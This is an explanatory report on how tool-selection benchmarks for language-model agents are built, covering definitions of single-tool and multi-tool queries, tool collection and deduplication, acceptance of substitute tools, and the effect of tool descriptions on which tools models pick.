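# Single-tool and multi-tool benchmarks for language-model agents: how they are built and how their difficulty compares

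## What tool selection is, and what counts as one tool or several

A large language model produces text. On its own, it cannot report today's weather, which was not in its training data, or book a restaurant table, which requires changing the restaurant's records. Developers get around both limits by giving the model tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the model, with the model writing the function calls and their inputs. Some tools provide information about the world, such as a weather service, some change it, such as a calendar tool, and others do calculations, such as a calculator. People usually call a model an agent when it works through a task by calling tools and acting on the results.

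In tool selection, a model picks one or more tools for a request. A benchmark for it consists of many requests, called queries, each labeled with the correct choice. Researchers commonly compare how well models do on single-tool queries, whose label is one tool, and multi-tool queries, whose label is two or more. Research groups count tools in different ways, which makes this comparison harder to interpret.

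### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user asks how the weather is today. In the basic pattern that Wang and colleagues describe, the model begins its reply as ordinary text ("It is") and then writes a call such as check_weather(). Once the call is complete, the system stops writing text and the weather server runs the call, returning "sunny". This result replaces the call, and the model finishes the sentence.

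*MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) divides a turn like this into four stages. The model first decides whether the request calls for a tool, then chooses one, here the weather service. It fills in the tool's parameters, which are inputs such as a city and a date, and finally uses the result in its answer. ReAct, a common prompting format that alternates reasoning with action, calls these stages Thought, Action, Action Input and Observation.

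Longer tasks repeat the cycle. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, write one step of it as a probability. At step t the agent has a history hₜ of everything it has seen and done so far. It produces some internal reasoning zₜ and then an external action aₜ, such as a tool call or a final answer:

P(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = P(zₜ | hₜ) × P(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The tool's output becomes a new observation in the history, which the agent uses in its next step. So an agent may have to select tools many times in one task, and a later selection can depend on what an earlier call returned.

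A selection benchmark in the strict sense covers only part of this loop. Huang and colleagues test only whether a model decides to use a tool and which tool it chooses. They put the two decisions in separate prompts so that the list of available tools cannot influence the first. No tool runs, so a model cannot fail because a server was down or because it misread a long result, which makes errors easy to attribute. But the model must name every tool in advance, from the query alone, which a working agent seldom has to do.

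Other benchmarks cover more of the turn. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) parses the model's function call as code and checks the inputs as well as the choice of function. It also tests whether a model can abstain from calling anything. In *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) and *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), the model calls real services and has to deliver an answer. A failure there can come from any of the four stages, so a low score does not by itself mean that the model chose its tools badly.

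Whether a request needs a tool depends on the model. Wang and colleagues note that tools have so far done little for translation, summarization or sentiment analysis, which a strong model already does well unaided. Huang and colleagues faced the same problem with borderline requests such as complex calculations. They gave these to GPT-4 first and marked a request as needing a tool if GPT-4 failed or declined. They gave the rest to eight models, and two human experts judged the answers. The researchers marked a request "no tool" only if all eight models handled it well, and discarded requests that only some models could handle. The finished test had 515 requests that need a tool and 515 that do not.

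### The selection task stated formally

Let T be the set of all tools in a dataset. For each query q, the benchmark gives the model a list L of n candidate tools from T, usually as names with short descriptions. The model returns a subset y of L, which may be empty. The label is one tool t for a single-tool query, or a set S of at least two tools for a multi-tool query. Huang and colleagues count an answer as correct when y matches the label exactly, so y = {t} for a single-tool query and y = S for a multi-tool query.

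The empty answer matters because the list may not contain a suitable tool. In one test, Huang and colleagues remove the tool t and the tools most similar to it from the list, so the only correct response is to pick nothing. Tools on the list that are not part of the correct answer are called distractors, so in this test every tool on the list is a distractor.

A model choosing from ten tools has 10 possible answers if it knows that exactly one is right, and 45 if it knows that exactly two are. If it may choose none, one or two, it has 56, and if it doesn't know how many tools the query requires, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The difficulty of a benchmark therefore depends partly on whether the prompt states the number of tools. Huang and colleagues ran their two-tool queries once allowing zero, one or two tools and once requiring exactly two. The counts of possible answers only describe blind guessing,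 and a long list of unrelated tools can be easier to choose from than a short list of very similar ones.

The definition also assumes that the label is the only right answer. If T contains two weather services that would both do the job, a model that picks the unlabelled one loses the point. This kind of overlap comes up at nearly every stage of building a benchmark.

### Four things that "multi-tool" can mean

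In its loosest sense, "multi-tool" means that several tools are available. If a phone assistant has tools for weather, maps, music and the calendar, and its owner asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow, only the weather tool is right, so the query is labelled single-tool. In ToolE, the dataset behind MetaTool, 20,630 of the 21,127 queries are of this kind, with one tool as the label.

In parallel use, a request calls for several tools, and none of them has to wait for another. For example, a user might ask for the forecast in Lisbon and the value of 200 pounds in euros. The weather tool and the currency tool can run in either order or at the same time. The only possible selection errors are leaving out a needed tool and adding an unneeded one.

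Sequential use differs in that one tool's output is another's input. "Text my sister the address of the nearest open pharmacy" requires a search and a message, and the message cannot be sent until the search has returned an address. *ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. A query q breaks down into subqueries q₁ to qₗ. Tool tᵢ solves subquery qᵢ and produces an intermediate answer aᵢ, which becomes one of the inputs to tool tᵢ₊₁. One query asks on which day of the week the English inventor of the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine was born. The first tool finds the inventor, Herbert Akroyd Stuart, the second finds his date of birth, 28 January 1864, and the third works out that this was a Thursday. All 995 queries in ToolHop are chains like this. Most use three tools (428 queries) or four (353), and the longest use seven.

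A multi-tool task may also draw on tools from several servers, the separate programs through which different providers offer their tools. For example, to post last month's sales total from an Airtable database to a Slack channel, an agent has to use tools from two companies. Multi-server tasks can be sequential, like this one, or parallel, like a request for two unrelated facts from two servers. In MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues report that 51.7% of tasks require tools from exactly two servers, 38.2% from three and 8.7% from four or more. The remaining 1.4% need only one server.

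Scoring does not always capture these differences. The queries in ToolE include both parallel and sequential use (Huang and colleagues call sequential use causal), but the label S is a set, which has no order. A model that would call two tools in the wrong order therefore gets full marks as long as it names both.

The number of tools is also separate from the number of calls and the length of the conversation. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of tools, describe an agent that calls a ticket-buying function in a loop until the purchase succeeds, which makes many calls to one tool. In MCP-Atlas, tasks require 4.1 tools on average, while the reference solutions average 9.8 calls. *MTU-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts its data by whether a dialogue has one turn or several and by whether it uses one tool or several. A customer who asks for a flight and changes the date two messages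 later produces a multi-turn, single-tool dialogue.

### Tools, APIs and servers

The word "tool" itself covers packages of very different sizes. An API, in the sense used here, is a single callable endpoint with its own name and parameters. In ToolE the distinction hardly matters, since a tool is a ChatGPT plugin with a name and a description and the model never calls it. In ToolBench, the dataset that accompanies ToolLLM, it matters a great deal. (A dataset by Xu and colleagues, also from 2023, has the same name.)

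Qin and colleagues built ToolBench from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where one tool may bundle several APIs. It contains 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, or nearly five per tool. To generate single-tool queries, they instructed ChatGPT to write requests that combine several APIs of the same tool. Their prompt gives the example of a climate news tool with one API for today's weather, one for historical climate and one for all recent climate news, where a good query would use all three. It also states that "A query that only uses one API call will not be accepted." A single-tool task in ToolBench is therefore designed to require several different calls. Comparing its single-tool scores with ToolE's means comparing a task that takes several API calls, with real responses to read in between, to the choice of one name from a list.

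Papers disagree about whether *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) includes multi-tool examples, probably because some count tools and others count functions. *ToolAlpaca* has 426 tools with an average of 4.85 functions each. A tool for public holidays, for instance, has one function to list holidays, one to search them and one to fetch the details. Of the 3,938 examples, 2,512 involve a single function call and 1,426 involve several, but each request concerns one tool. The comparison tables of Qin and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues mark *ToolAlpaca* as having no multi-tool cases. The table in *MTU-Bench* marks it as having them, but the text lists it among the works that lack them.

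Newer benchmarks add a further level, the server, which comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Without a standard, a developer has to write custom code for each service an agent needs to reach. Under MCP, a provider runs a server, a program that offers a group of tools in a uniform way, so an agent can use servers for GitHub, Slack and a local file system in the same way. According to Bandi and colleagues, MCP standardizes finding servers, listing the tools on each, passing parameters of the right type and receiving results. The models in their study worked with 36 MCP servers, which together offered 220 tools, about six per server.

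An MCP server corresponds roughly to what RapidAPI calls a tool, and an MCP tool to what RapidAPI calls an API. A ToolBench query that combines three APIs of the climate-news tool is therefore a single-tool task in RapidAPI's terms, but on an MCP benchmark it would be a three-tool task on a single server, with the same difficulty.

### The main datasets

The table lists the datasets that come up most often in the rest of the report and shows what their creators count as "single" and "multi." The ToolAlpaca entries are based on the number of function calls and the Berkeley leaderboard entries on the form of the interaction, because their creators describe them in those terms.

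| Dataset | Authors and year | Source of the tools | Single | Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolE (MetaTool) | Huang and colleagues, 2024 | OpenAI's list of ChatGPT plugins | One tool answers the query | Two tools, in parallel or in sequence |
| ToolBench | Qin and colleagues, 2023 | RapidAPI marketplace | Several APIs of one tool | APIs of several tools from the same category or collection |
| ToolAlpaca | Tang and colleagues, 2023 | Names from the public-apis repository, documentation by a language model | One function call | Several function calls within one tool |
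| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Patil and colleagues, 2025 | Functions from experts and users | Single-turn calls | Serial and parallel calls; multi-step tasks |
| MTU-Bench | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Existing dialogue datasets, converted into tools | One tool, over one or several turns | Several tools, over one or several turns |
| ToolHop | Ye and colleagues, 2025 | Tools generated to fit each query | None | A chain of three to seven tools |
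| MCP-Atlas | Bandi and colleagues, 2026 | 36 production MCP servers | None | Two to eight tools, nearly always on two or more servers |

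## Collecting the tools and removing duplicates

Most research groups building tool-selection benchmarks have taken their tools from a plugin store, an API marketplace, a language model that generates tools or, more recently, a registry of MCP servers. The source affects whether anyone can run the tools and how many of them do the same job.

### Where the tools come from

Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's list of ChatGPT plugins because many people already used them. They copied the names and descriptions of 390 plugins. They later dropped those with unclear descriptions, those that only helped users find other plugins, and general AI plugins that covered too many uses to test.

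Qin and colleagues built ToolBench from RapidAPI, a marketplace where anyone can list an API. For each API, they collected the description, the parameters, code for calling it and an example response, so a model could call the real service. Many of the listed APIs work badly, so the group tested all 53,190 APIs, which belonged to 10,853 tools. They discarded APIs that failed, were consistently slow, or returned error messages or raw HTML, which left 3,451 tools and 16,464 APIs. Some of these APIs later broke, and the filter never checked whether two APIs did the same thing.

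Invented tools avoid some of these problems. In ToolAlpaca, for example, a language model wrote the documentation. Such tools need no access keys and never go offline, and the designers can control how much they overlap. But they are less realistic. Qin and colleagues point out that ToolAlpaca contains no calls to real services, so a model trained on it gets no examples of what a real service returns.

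*ETOM* (Dong, Huang et al., 2025) takes its tools from Glama, a public registry of MCP servers, starting with the top 50 servers in each category. GPT-4.1 judged whether each server offered something a language model cannot do alone, and people reviewed the borderline cases. This removed simple calculators, servers that only extend an agent's memory or reasoning, and developer templates. The final collection has 491 servers with 2,375 tools. These are tools that people build for agents today, and each has a description and a formal list of inputs. *ETOM* simulates the tools' results instead of running them, while other groups test on live servers.

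### One query, several right tools

Independent providers often build tools that do the same thing. The plugin list had several weather tools, including MixerBox_Weather, which offers worldwide updates and forecasts, and Weather_Forecast, which offers current weather and forecasts for any location. Suppose a benchmark gives a model these two tools and a third weather tool, along with the query "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" The query's label is MixerBox_Weather because someone wrote the query from that tool's description. A model that picks either of the other two would give the user a good answer, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

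If the model cannot tell the three apart and picks one at random, it has a one in three chance of matching the label on such queries. If a query needs two tools and each has three interchangeable versions, only one of the nine sensible pairs matches the label, so the chance falls to one in nine. In general, if the k tools in a label have m₁, m₂, …, mₖ interchangeable versions, the chance of matching it is 1/(m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ). Overlap can therefore make a multi-tool set look harder than a single-tool set even when the model understands both equally well.

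Real models do not pick evenly. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, took APIs from ToolBench's collection and formed ten groups of five interchangeable ones, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation. They wrote 100 queries per group that all five APIs could answer, and rotated the order of the list so that each API appeared first equally often. For each of seven models they measured how far its choices were from an even split:

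δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

Here Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to API i. The value is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same API. The models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. Most of them favored the same APIs, so these models can gain or lose points together depending on which API is labeled correct.

Blankenstein and colleagues also found that a close match between the query and a tool's description was the strongest predictor of which tool a model chose. Benchmark writers usually base their queries on the labelled tool's description, which probably makes models more likely to choose that tool. The one-in-three figure is therefore likely too pessimistic for most datasets.

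### Merging tools until one label fits

To deal with overlap between tools, Huang and colleagues turned each plugin description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then ran hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest items into larger and larger groups, and used the clusters as a guide to merge and split the tools by hand.

The researchers merged plugins with similar functions into one tool, so the weather plugins became WeatherTool. They judged each merger by whether the combined tool would make sense in daily life, so a plugin that books flights and trains could be merged with one that only books hotels. Other plugins did several jobs that belonged in different groups. SummarizeAnything_pr, for example, summarized YouTube videos, web pages and PDFs, so the researchers split it between a video tool and a tool for documents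 and web pages.

Huang and colleagues had already written the single-tool queries. For a merged tool they only had to change the label, but for a split tool they had to reassign each query by hand. They named the new tools themselves and had ChatGPT write the descriptions. Then they looked up the ten nearest neighbors of every tool and checked whether any more tools needed merging or splitting.

Merging duplicates reduced the 390 plugins to 195 tools. FinanceTool replaced 22 plugins and ProductSearch replaced 19. The group wrote its multi-tool queries only after this step, because a query with two labels is harder to relabel than one with a single label.

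### What the silhouette coefficient shows

As evidence that the procedure worked, Huang and colleagues used the silhouette coefficient, a measure of how clearly points fall into clusters. Here each point is the embedding of a tool description. For a tool i, let a be its average distance to the other tools in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the tools in the nearest other cluster. Then:

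s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, then s = 0.6. The coefficient for the collection is the average of s over all tools. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

Huang and colleagues treat a high coefficient as a sign of overlap, since duplicate weather tools, for example, would form a tight clump. Merging them into one tool should spread the collection more evenly and lower the coefficient. They compared the 390 original descriptions with the 195 new ones, using the same number of clusters, and the coefficient fell.

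This is weak evidence. All the values lie between roughly 0.015 and 0.045, which indicates almost no clustering even in the original list, which contained 22 plugins that the researchers thought could be a single finance tool. Halving the number of tools may also change the coefficient by itself, because with 50 clusters the average cluster shrinks from about eight tools to four. Deleting 195 plugins at random and measuring again would be a useful control, but Huang and colleagues compared only the collections before and after merging.

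A low value could also mean either that the tools are distinct and evenly spread or that each tool partly overlaps with the next, as flight, rail, hotel and trip-planning tools might. In the second case, many queries would still have several right answers. The final collection has both a ResearchFinder and a ResearchHelper, and both a TripTool and a TripAdviceTool. Judging by their names, the tools in each pair may overlap.

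A more direct method is to ask people which tool they would choose. Huang and colleagues did this to compare humans with models, collecting 240 responses across four kinds of question. People chose the labelled tool 86% of the time when the list also contained the tools most similar to it. Some of the other 14% of choices must be ordinary mistakes. But when two tools fit equally well, about half of people would pick the labelled one by chance, so more than 14% of queries could be ambiguous.

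### What merging costs

Merging gives every query one clear label, but it also removes the near-duplicates that are common in real collections. A model tested on the merged tools never has to choose between two weather providers that differ in coverage or detail. Two studies cited in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) found that models call functions less accurately as the collection grows or as similar tools are added. Merging leaves fewer tools and fewer similar ones, so it probably makes the test easier than real use. However, some of the drop with similar tools could come from scoring, if the benchmark counted calls to the added tools as errors even when those tools could do the job.

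Merged tools also don't exist as working services. For example, no real service called FinanceTool does the work of the 22 plugins merged into it. This doesn't matter for ToolE, which doesn't run the calls, but a benchmark that does would have to build the merged service first.

The drawback of merging duplicate tools affects single-tool and multi-tool queries unequally. Huang and colleagues built their multi-tool queries from the 15 tools that replaced the most duplicate plugins.

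### Accepting several correct answers

A benchmark can also keep duplicate tools and give credit for any tool that works. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) think this is unnecessary. In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, they pooled 34 datasets into a collection of about 43,000 tools, merged only identical toolsets, and kept one label per query. They argue that people usually pick the most suitable tool even when several are similar, and that a good model should be able to do the same. For example, a search tool with a language setting is better than one without for a request to search news in Chinese.

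This is a good argument for queries that contain such a detail, but it assumes that the labeled tool is the best one in the whole collection. Each label comes from the original dataset, whose creators did not compare their tools with those in the other 33 datasets. If the query only asks whether it will rain, there may be no difference between the tools for a model to notice.

Results on ToolBench suggest that its labels leave out valid substitutes. Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA, a model they had trained on ToolBench, with either the labelled APIs for each task or the top five APIs found by a retriever, a search component that shortlists tools from the full collection. The average pass rate was slightly higher with the retrieved APIs (67.3%) than with the labelled ones (66.7%), although the labelled APIs should have been the better set. Qin and colleagues explain that many labelled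 APIs have similar replacements, some with better functions, and that the retriever found them.

The difference of 0.6 points is too small to show that the retrieved APIs were better, and the pass rate rose on three kinds of task and fell on three. The pass rate did not drop overall even though the retriever often missed labelled APIs, which is more informative. This result depends on the retriever, which Qin and colleagues had trained on ToolBench's own data. When Shi and colleagues used a general-purpose retriever, bge-large, on ToolBench's single-tool tasks, GPT-3.5's pass rate fell by 11.4 points to 50.6%. So the collection may contain the substitutes, but a weak retriever doesn't find them reliably.

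Recent datasets label the substitutes directly. Dong and colleagues build "equal function sets" by finding pairs of tools with very similar descriptions, having a language model judge whether each pair is equivalent, and joining the equivalent pairs. This gives 145 candidate sets. Joining pairs can group tools that aren't equivalent, because A may be equivalent to B and B to C without A being equivalent to C. As a second check, they retrieve ten relevant tools for each query and have GPT-4.1 pick those that could fulfil it, and people review the doubtful cases.

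One candidate set contained the note-listing tools of both Notion and HackMD, two note-taking services. Their descriptions are similar, but Notion's tool doesn't help someone looking for documents in HackMD, so the reviewers removed it. After this check, 95 sets remained, and a model gets full credit for choosing any tool in the right set. For queries that need tools from several servers, Dong and colleagues apply the sets to each step.

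Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, added substitute tools to an existing benchmark of 7,360 queries that Shi and colleagues had collected. They used a language model to break each query into steps, one per labelled tool, and retrieved 20 candidate tools for each step. A second model judged which candidates could replace the labelled tool, answering "no" in doubtful cases. They then formed every combination of the accepted tools and used a third model to check whether each combination could complete the whole request. They found a substitute for 67.9% of the steps and an average of 5.3 valid combinations per query, including the original.

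Scoring against all of these combinations raised the NDCG@10 scores of eight retrievers by 4.6 to 8.5 points. NDCG@10 is measured here out of 100 and is higher when the right tools are near the top of a list of ten. The scores could not have fallen, because the original label still counts, so the rise is meaningful only if the substitutes work. To test this, Zhu and colleagues replaced the labelled APIs with substitutes on 568 ToolBench tasks. Pass rates were 3.5 to 6.5 points higher than with the labelled APIs in all six categories. Some of this gain may come from labelled APIs that had stopped working, but the gain would be hard to explain if most of the substitutes were wrong.

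When substitutes also counted as correct, training a retriever on tool data improved its score by only 3.8 points, compared with 7.2 under the single labels. About half of the apparent improvement came from learning which of several suitable tools the dataset had labelled.

Zhu and colleagues judged equivalence from the documentation without running the tools, so some substitutes may not work. The risk is greatest for queries where one tool needs another's output, because a login token from one company's service, for example, won't work on another's. They write that their final check rejects combinations that mix platforms in this way, but in the published prompt for that check they told the model to assume, without verifying, that tokens and similar values pass between tools. Some of the multi-tool combinations they count as correct might therefore fail in practice.

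## Writing the tool descriptions

Once a research group has chosen its tools, it needs a text for each one, because a model learns what a tool does by reading about it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, describe an MCP tool as having four parts: a name, a description, a schema and the code that does the work. The schema is the formal list of the tool's parameters and their types. The model sees everything except the code. If Mᵢ stands for the visible parts of tool tᵢ, the model's choice for a query q is:

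t* = the tool tᵢ with the highest P(tᵢ | q, Mᵢ)

A model can tell apart two weather services that run the same code only if the text describing them differs. The model may call no tool if the right tool's description is too thin, or call the wrong tool if that tool's description is too broad.

### When several tools do the same job

To test how much the wording matters, Wang and colleagues collected ten groups of five MCP servers that do the same job, such as five file-system servers. In each group they rewrote one server's description and left the other four unchanged. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick one of the five for each of 100 queries per group. It picked the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split. The rate ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

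The even split is a doubtful baseline because models favor some equivalent tools over others, as Blankenstein and colleagues found. The researchers should have compared each server's share with its share under its old description. But the rewritten server did well in all ten groups, and it is unlikely that all ten were already favorites.

All five servers could do the job, so the experiment doesn't show that the model chose better. When a benchmark's tools overlap, the wording of their descriptions therefore partly determines whether a model's choice matches the label.

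### How MetaTool got its descriptions

OpenAI's plugin list had two descriptions for each plugin, a short one for users and another for the model. The model's description could run to 8,000 characters and often included instructions on handling the tool's input and output. Huang and colleagues used the short one because their benchmark never calls a tool, so the instructions were unnecessary. The short description of an air-quality plugin, for example, is "Planning something outdoors? Get the 2-day air quality forecast for your city."

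However, ChatGPT's prompt for writing the queries included both descriptions, so a query could depend on a detail that the tested model never sees. This probably affects few queries, because the two descriptions were identical for most plugins.

ChatGPT wrote new descriptions for merged and split tools from the old ones. The descriptions of both weather plugins mentioned in the previous section included forecasts and worldwide coverage. The description of the merged WeatherTool, "Provide you with the latest weather information," mentions neither. A model asked whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow must therefore assume that "latest" includes tomorrow.

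The paper's list of example tools gives FinanceTool, which replaced 22 plugins, a description that clearly belongs to a history tool. It starts "Begin an exciting journey through time, interact with historical events". The mistake may exist only in the printed list, but if it is also in the dataset, no failed call would have revealed it, because the benchmark never runs its tools.

### Two early experiments on wording

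Huang and colleagues also tested how tool descriptions affect which tools models choose. They first plotted how often models chose each tool correctly against the length of its description. The fitted line rises, so they concluded that more detailed descriptions help models choose correctly.

This is only a correlation across tools. Tools with long descriptions may do more unusual things, which would make them easier to tell apart. ChatGPT also wrote the queries from the descriptions, so a longer description may share more words with its queries. A better test would lengthen a tool's description and keep the queries fixed.

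In the other experiment, GPT-4 and Llama2-70b each rewrote the tool descriptions, and eight models from 2023 chose tools using the new versions. The table shows the change in the share of correct choices, in percentage points.

| Model choosing the tools | Text rewritten by GPT-4 | Text rewritten by Llama2-70b |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.44 | +5.42 |
| ChatGLM2 | −10.85 | +1.44 |
| Llama2-7b | −5.77 | −6.12 |
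| Llama2-13b | −1.23 | +7.83 |
| Vicuna-7b | +2.38 | +3.05 |
| Vicuna-13b | +7.24 | +2.58 |
| Vicuna-33b | +14.49 | −4.37 |
| Koala-13b | −3.31 | −5.02 |
| Average | +0.32 | +0.60 |

The averages are close to zero, but individual models gained or lost a lot. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Vicuna models gained from GPT-4's rewritten descriptions because their training data came largely from conversations with ChatGPT. They advise developers to pick a rewriting model that suits the model using the tool.

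The evidence that models do better with descriptions written by a related model is mixed. ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as GPT-4, gained nothing from GPT-4's descriptions and 5 points from Llama's. Llama2-70b's descriptions helped one of the smaller Llama2 models and hurt the other. The results do show that a benchmark builder can change the ranking of models by changing who writes the descriptions.

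### Later tests of rewriting

These eight models are now far behind the best ones, but researchers have since run similar tests on newer models. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new descriptions for ToolBench tools from each tool's name alone. They measured tool selection with the F1 score, which is high when a tool receives most of the queries meant for it and few others.

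When the model chose from a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools, the new descriptions lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points. When a retriever first picked 20 candidates from about 16,000 tools, they raised F1 by 1.5 to 2.1 points. A likely reason is that a retriever compares the query with the descriptions, so a fuller description makes the right tool easier to find, whereas a fixed list already contains the right tool.

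The researchers then showed the language model which queries had wrongly gone to a tool and which the tool had missed. One rewrite based on these errors raised F1 by 4.45 points in the retrieval setting, and up to ten rounds of rewriting added only about 0.2 points more. On fixed lists, where F1 was already about 91%, repeated rewriting raised it by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Descriptions optimized on fixed lists gained only 0.4 to 1.0 points in the retrieval setting, so how good a description is depends on which tools it competes with.

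ToolBench's original descriptions are short notes for developers, such as "Search Book by its name", which leave a lot of room for improvement. Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft also tested a company chat agent that sends each request to one or more of nine skills, such as email or calendar. People had tuned its skill descriptions by hand. F1 was 79.4% with these descriptions. When a model wrote one skill's description from its name, F1 was 78.4% on average, and it rose to 79.2% after one rewrite based on errors. The remaining 0.2-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

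They argue that no rewrite can separate two skills whose functions overlap, such as one for internal company knowledge and one for people search. The rewritten description of the company-knowledge skill raised that skill's score on the training queries by 31 points over the model's first description, but raised the agent's overall test score by only 3.9. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the test score covers all nine skills and one description can't move it much. The conclusion is still plausible, since a description that accurately covers a shared function will attract the same queries as the other skill's description.

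Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, tested rewritten tool descriptions on single-tool and multi-tool tasks. GPT-4.1 attempted tasks from StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench built to give stable results. A task counted as a success only if the model chose the right tool and completed the call at every step. After each step the researchers ran the correct call, whatever the model had done, so that a mistake did not affect later steps.

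| Descriptions | Single-tool tasks | Multi-tool tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2% | 33.5% | 25.7 |
| Rewritten by a model following general guidelines | 61.6% | 41.5% | 20.1 |
| Rewritten by a small model trained for this | 60.7% | 44.6% | 16.1 |

Better descriptions helped a little on single-tool tasks and much more on multi-tool tasks, which closed over a third of the gap between them. With the descriptions in the second row, the share of individual steps that succeeded on multi-tool tasks fell from 62.3% to 60.2%, but more whole tasks succeeded because the failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. Small gains at each step adding up over several steps therefore can't explain the improvement in that row.

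Guo and colleagues also tested EasyTool, a rewriting method with prompts designed for ChatGPT and Vicuna. With GPT-4.1, its descriptions did worse than the originals on StableToolBench but better on two other collections, of film and music APIs. A rewriting method that suited older models can therefore lower newer models' scores, consistent with Huang and colleagues' results. On the Berkeley leaderboard's tasks, the descriptions from the specially trained model raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by up to 2.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by up to 1.4.

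### Weaknesses of descriptions written by models

Tool descriptions in a synthetic corpus, written by a language model, tend to be more uniform than those in a real collection. Guo and colleagues checked 4,585 tools for five kinds of information: when to use the tool, which other tool must supply an input, what the tool returns, what values its parameters accept, and which parameters go together. Each kind appeared in fewer than 12% of the original descriptions. After a model rewrote the descriptions following guidelines, 98.6% described the output. A specially trained model stated when to use the tool in 97.2% of cases.

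Real tool lists mix thorough descriptions with one-line ones, and models tend to choose tools with thorough ones, as the experiment with five equivalent servers showed. A benchmark in which every description is thorough can't test whether a model still picks the right tool when a wrong one has a better description.

Synthetic descriptions also often omit limits and failure conditions. A model that writes from a tool's name or a few lines of advertising lacks details such as a restriction to certain countries or a maximum of 100 results. Human writers omit these details too, but they can look them up or remember them.

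A model may also fill such gaps by guessing. Guo and colleagues give the example of an API for Walk Score, which rates how walkable a place is. Its original description was "Get Walk Score", and the note on its format parameter came from an unrelated film API. From the schema alone, without any runs of the tool, their model inferred the plausible constraints that latitude must lie between −90 and 90, that the options for cycling and public transport accept only the value "1", and that the tool is unsuitable for live traffic data. The researchers acknowledge that their model may sometimes invent limits that the server doesn't enforce. An invented limit in a description might lead an agent to reject a tool that would have worked.

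Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk when they completed ToolBench's documentation for *More Vulnerable than You Think*. They gave GPT-4o the original documentation, a list of what was missing, examples they had completed by hand, and the results of calls to the tool. The last step requires a tool that runs, which rules out merged tools such as ToolE's FinanceTool.

### Does the text suit the model that wrote it?

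Descriptions may also favor the model that wrote them, or models like it. The rewriting results from 2023 offer some support for this. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a related effect on names in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*. Small models often call plausibly named tools that aren't on the list, which the researchers attribute to naming habits from training. So they renamed the tools and parameters to fit each model and left the descriptions unchanged.

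To rename a tool, they show the model its description and ask for a suitable name 32 times, with some randomness. For each candidate name sᵢ they then count how many of the others have nearly the same spelling:

φ(sᵢ) = the number of other candidates sⱼ with d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × ℓ

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and ℓ is the length of the longest candidate. The method picks the name with the highest φ, on the assumption that a name the model produces repeatedly appeared often in its training data.

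On MetaTool, the new names raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.5% to 70.4% when the list contained similar tools, and from 78.7% to 88.3% on two-tool queries. Calls to tools that didn't exist fell by 80%. But Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on two-tool queries fell from 75.1% to 72.6%. Larger models benefited less on average, but GPT-4.1-mini gained 12.1 points on two-tool queries.

Much of the gain probably comes from clearer names rather than names that suit a particular model. When two people with software engineering backgrounds renamed the tools by hand, Llama3.1-8B scored 69.3% and 86.5% on the same two tests, almost as high as with the names it chose itself. Names chosen by Qwen2.5-7B raised Llama's accuracy with similar tools by 8.1 points, compared with 8.9 points for Llama's own names. Three annotators also found the method's names easier to understand in about half of their comparisons,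 and preferred the original names in a tenth. For example, the method renamed Figlet, a tool that turns text into ASCII art, to ascii_converter.

Names like Figlet may also distort comparisons within ToolE. Many of its single-tool labels are plugin brand names. The labels of its two-tool queries all come from the 15 tools that replaced the most plugins, which the researchers gave plain names such as JobTool and NewsTool. This probably makes the two-tool queries somewhat easier relative to the single-tool ones.

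### Descriptions that developers publish

To compare these descriptions with real ones, Wang and colleagues examined 10,831 public MCP servers gathered by March 2025. They extracted each tool's description and code, then had gpt-4o-mini compare the two and list the problems. They sorted these problems into 18 types of defect in four categories.

| Heading | Defects and number of cases | Selection rate, poor → good text |
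|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Tool name that other tools also use (7,894); confusing account of what the tool does (3,572); no statement of when to use it (2,972); confusing statement of when to use it (1,583) | 6.2% → 17.8% |
| Accuracy | Wrong meaning for a parameter (3,449); unclear limits (1,137); undeclared behavior (931); claimed behavior that doesn't exist (572); wrong parameter type (203); behavior that contradicts the text (72) | 7.1% → 15.9% |
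| Completeness | No account of what the tool returns (3,093); parameters without a description (1,285); missing side effects (773); missing parameter type (14) | 8.4% → 14.3% |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant detail (2,904); too many technical terms (467); useless qualifiers (324); repetition (154) | 9.1% → 10.6% |

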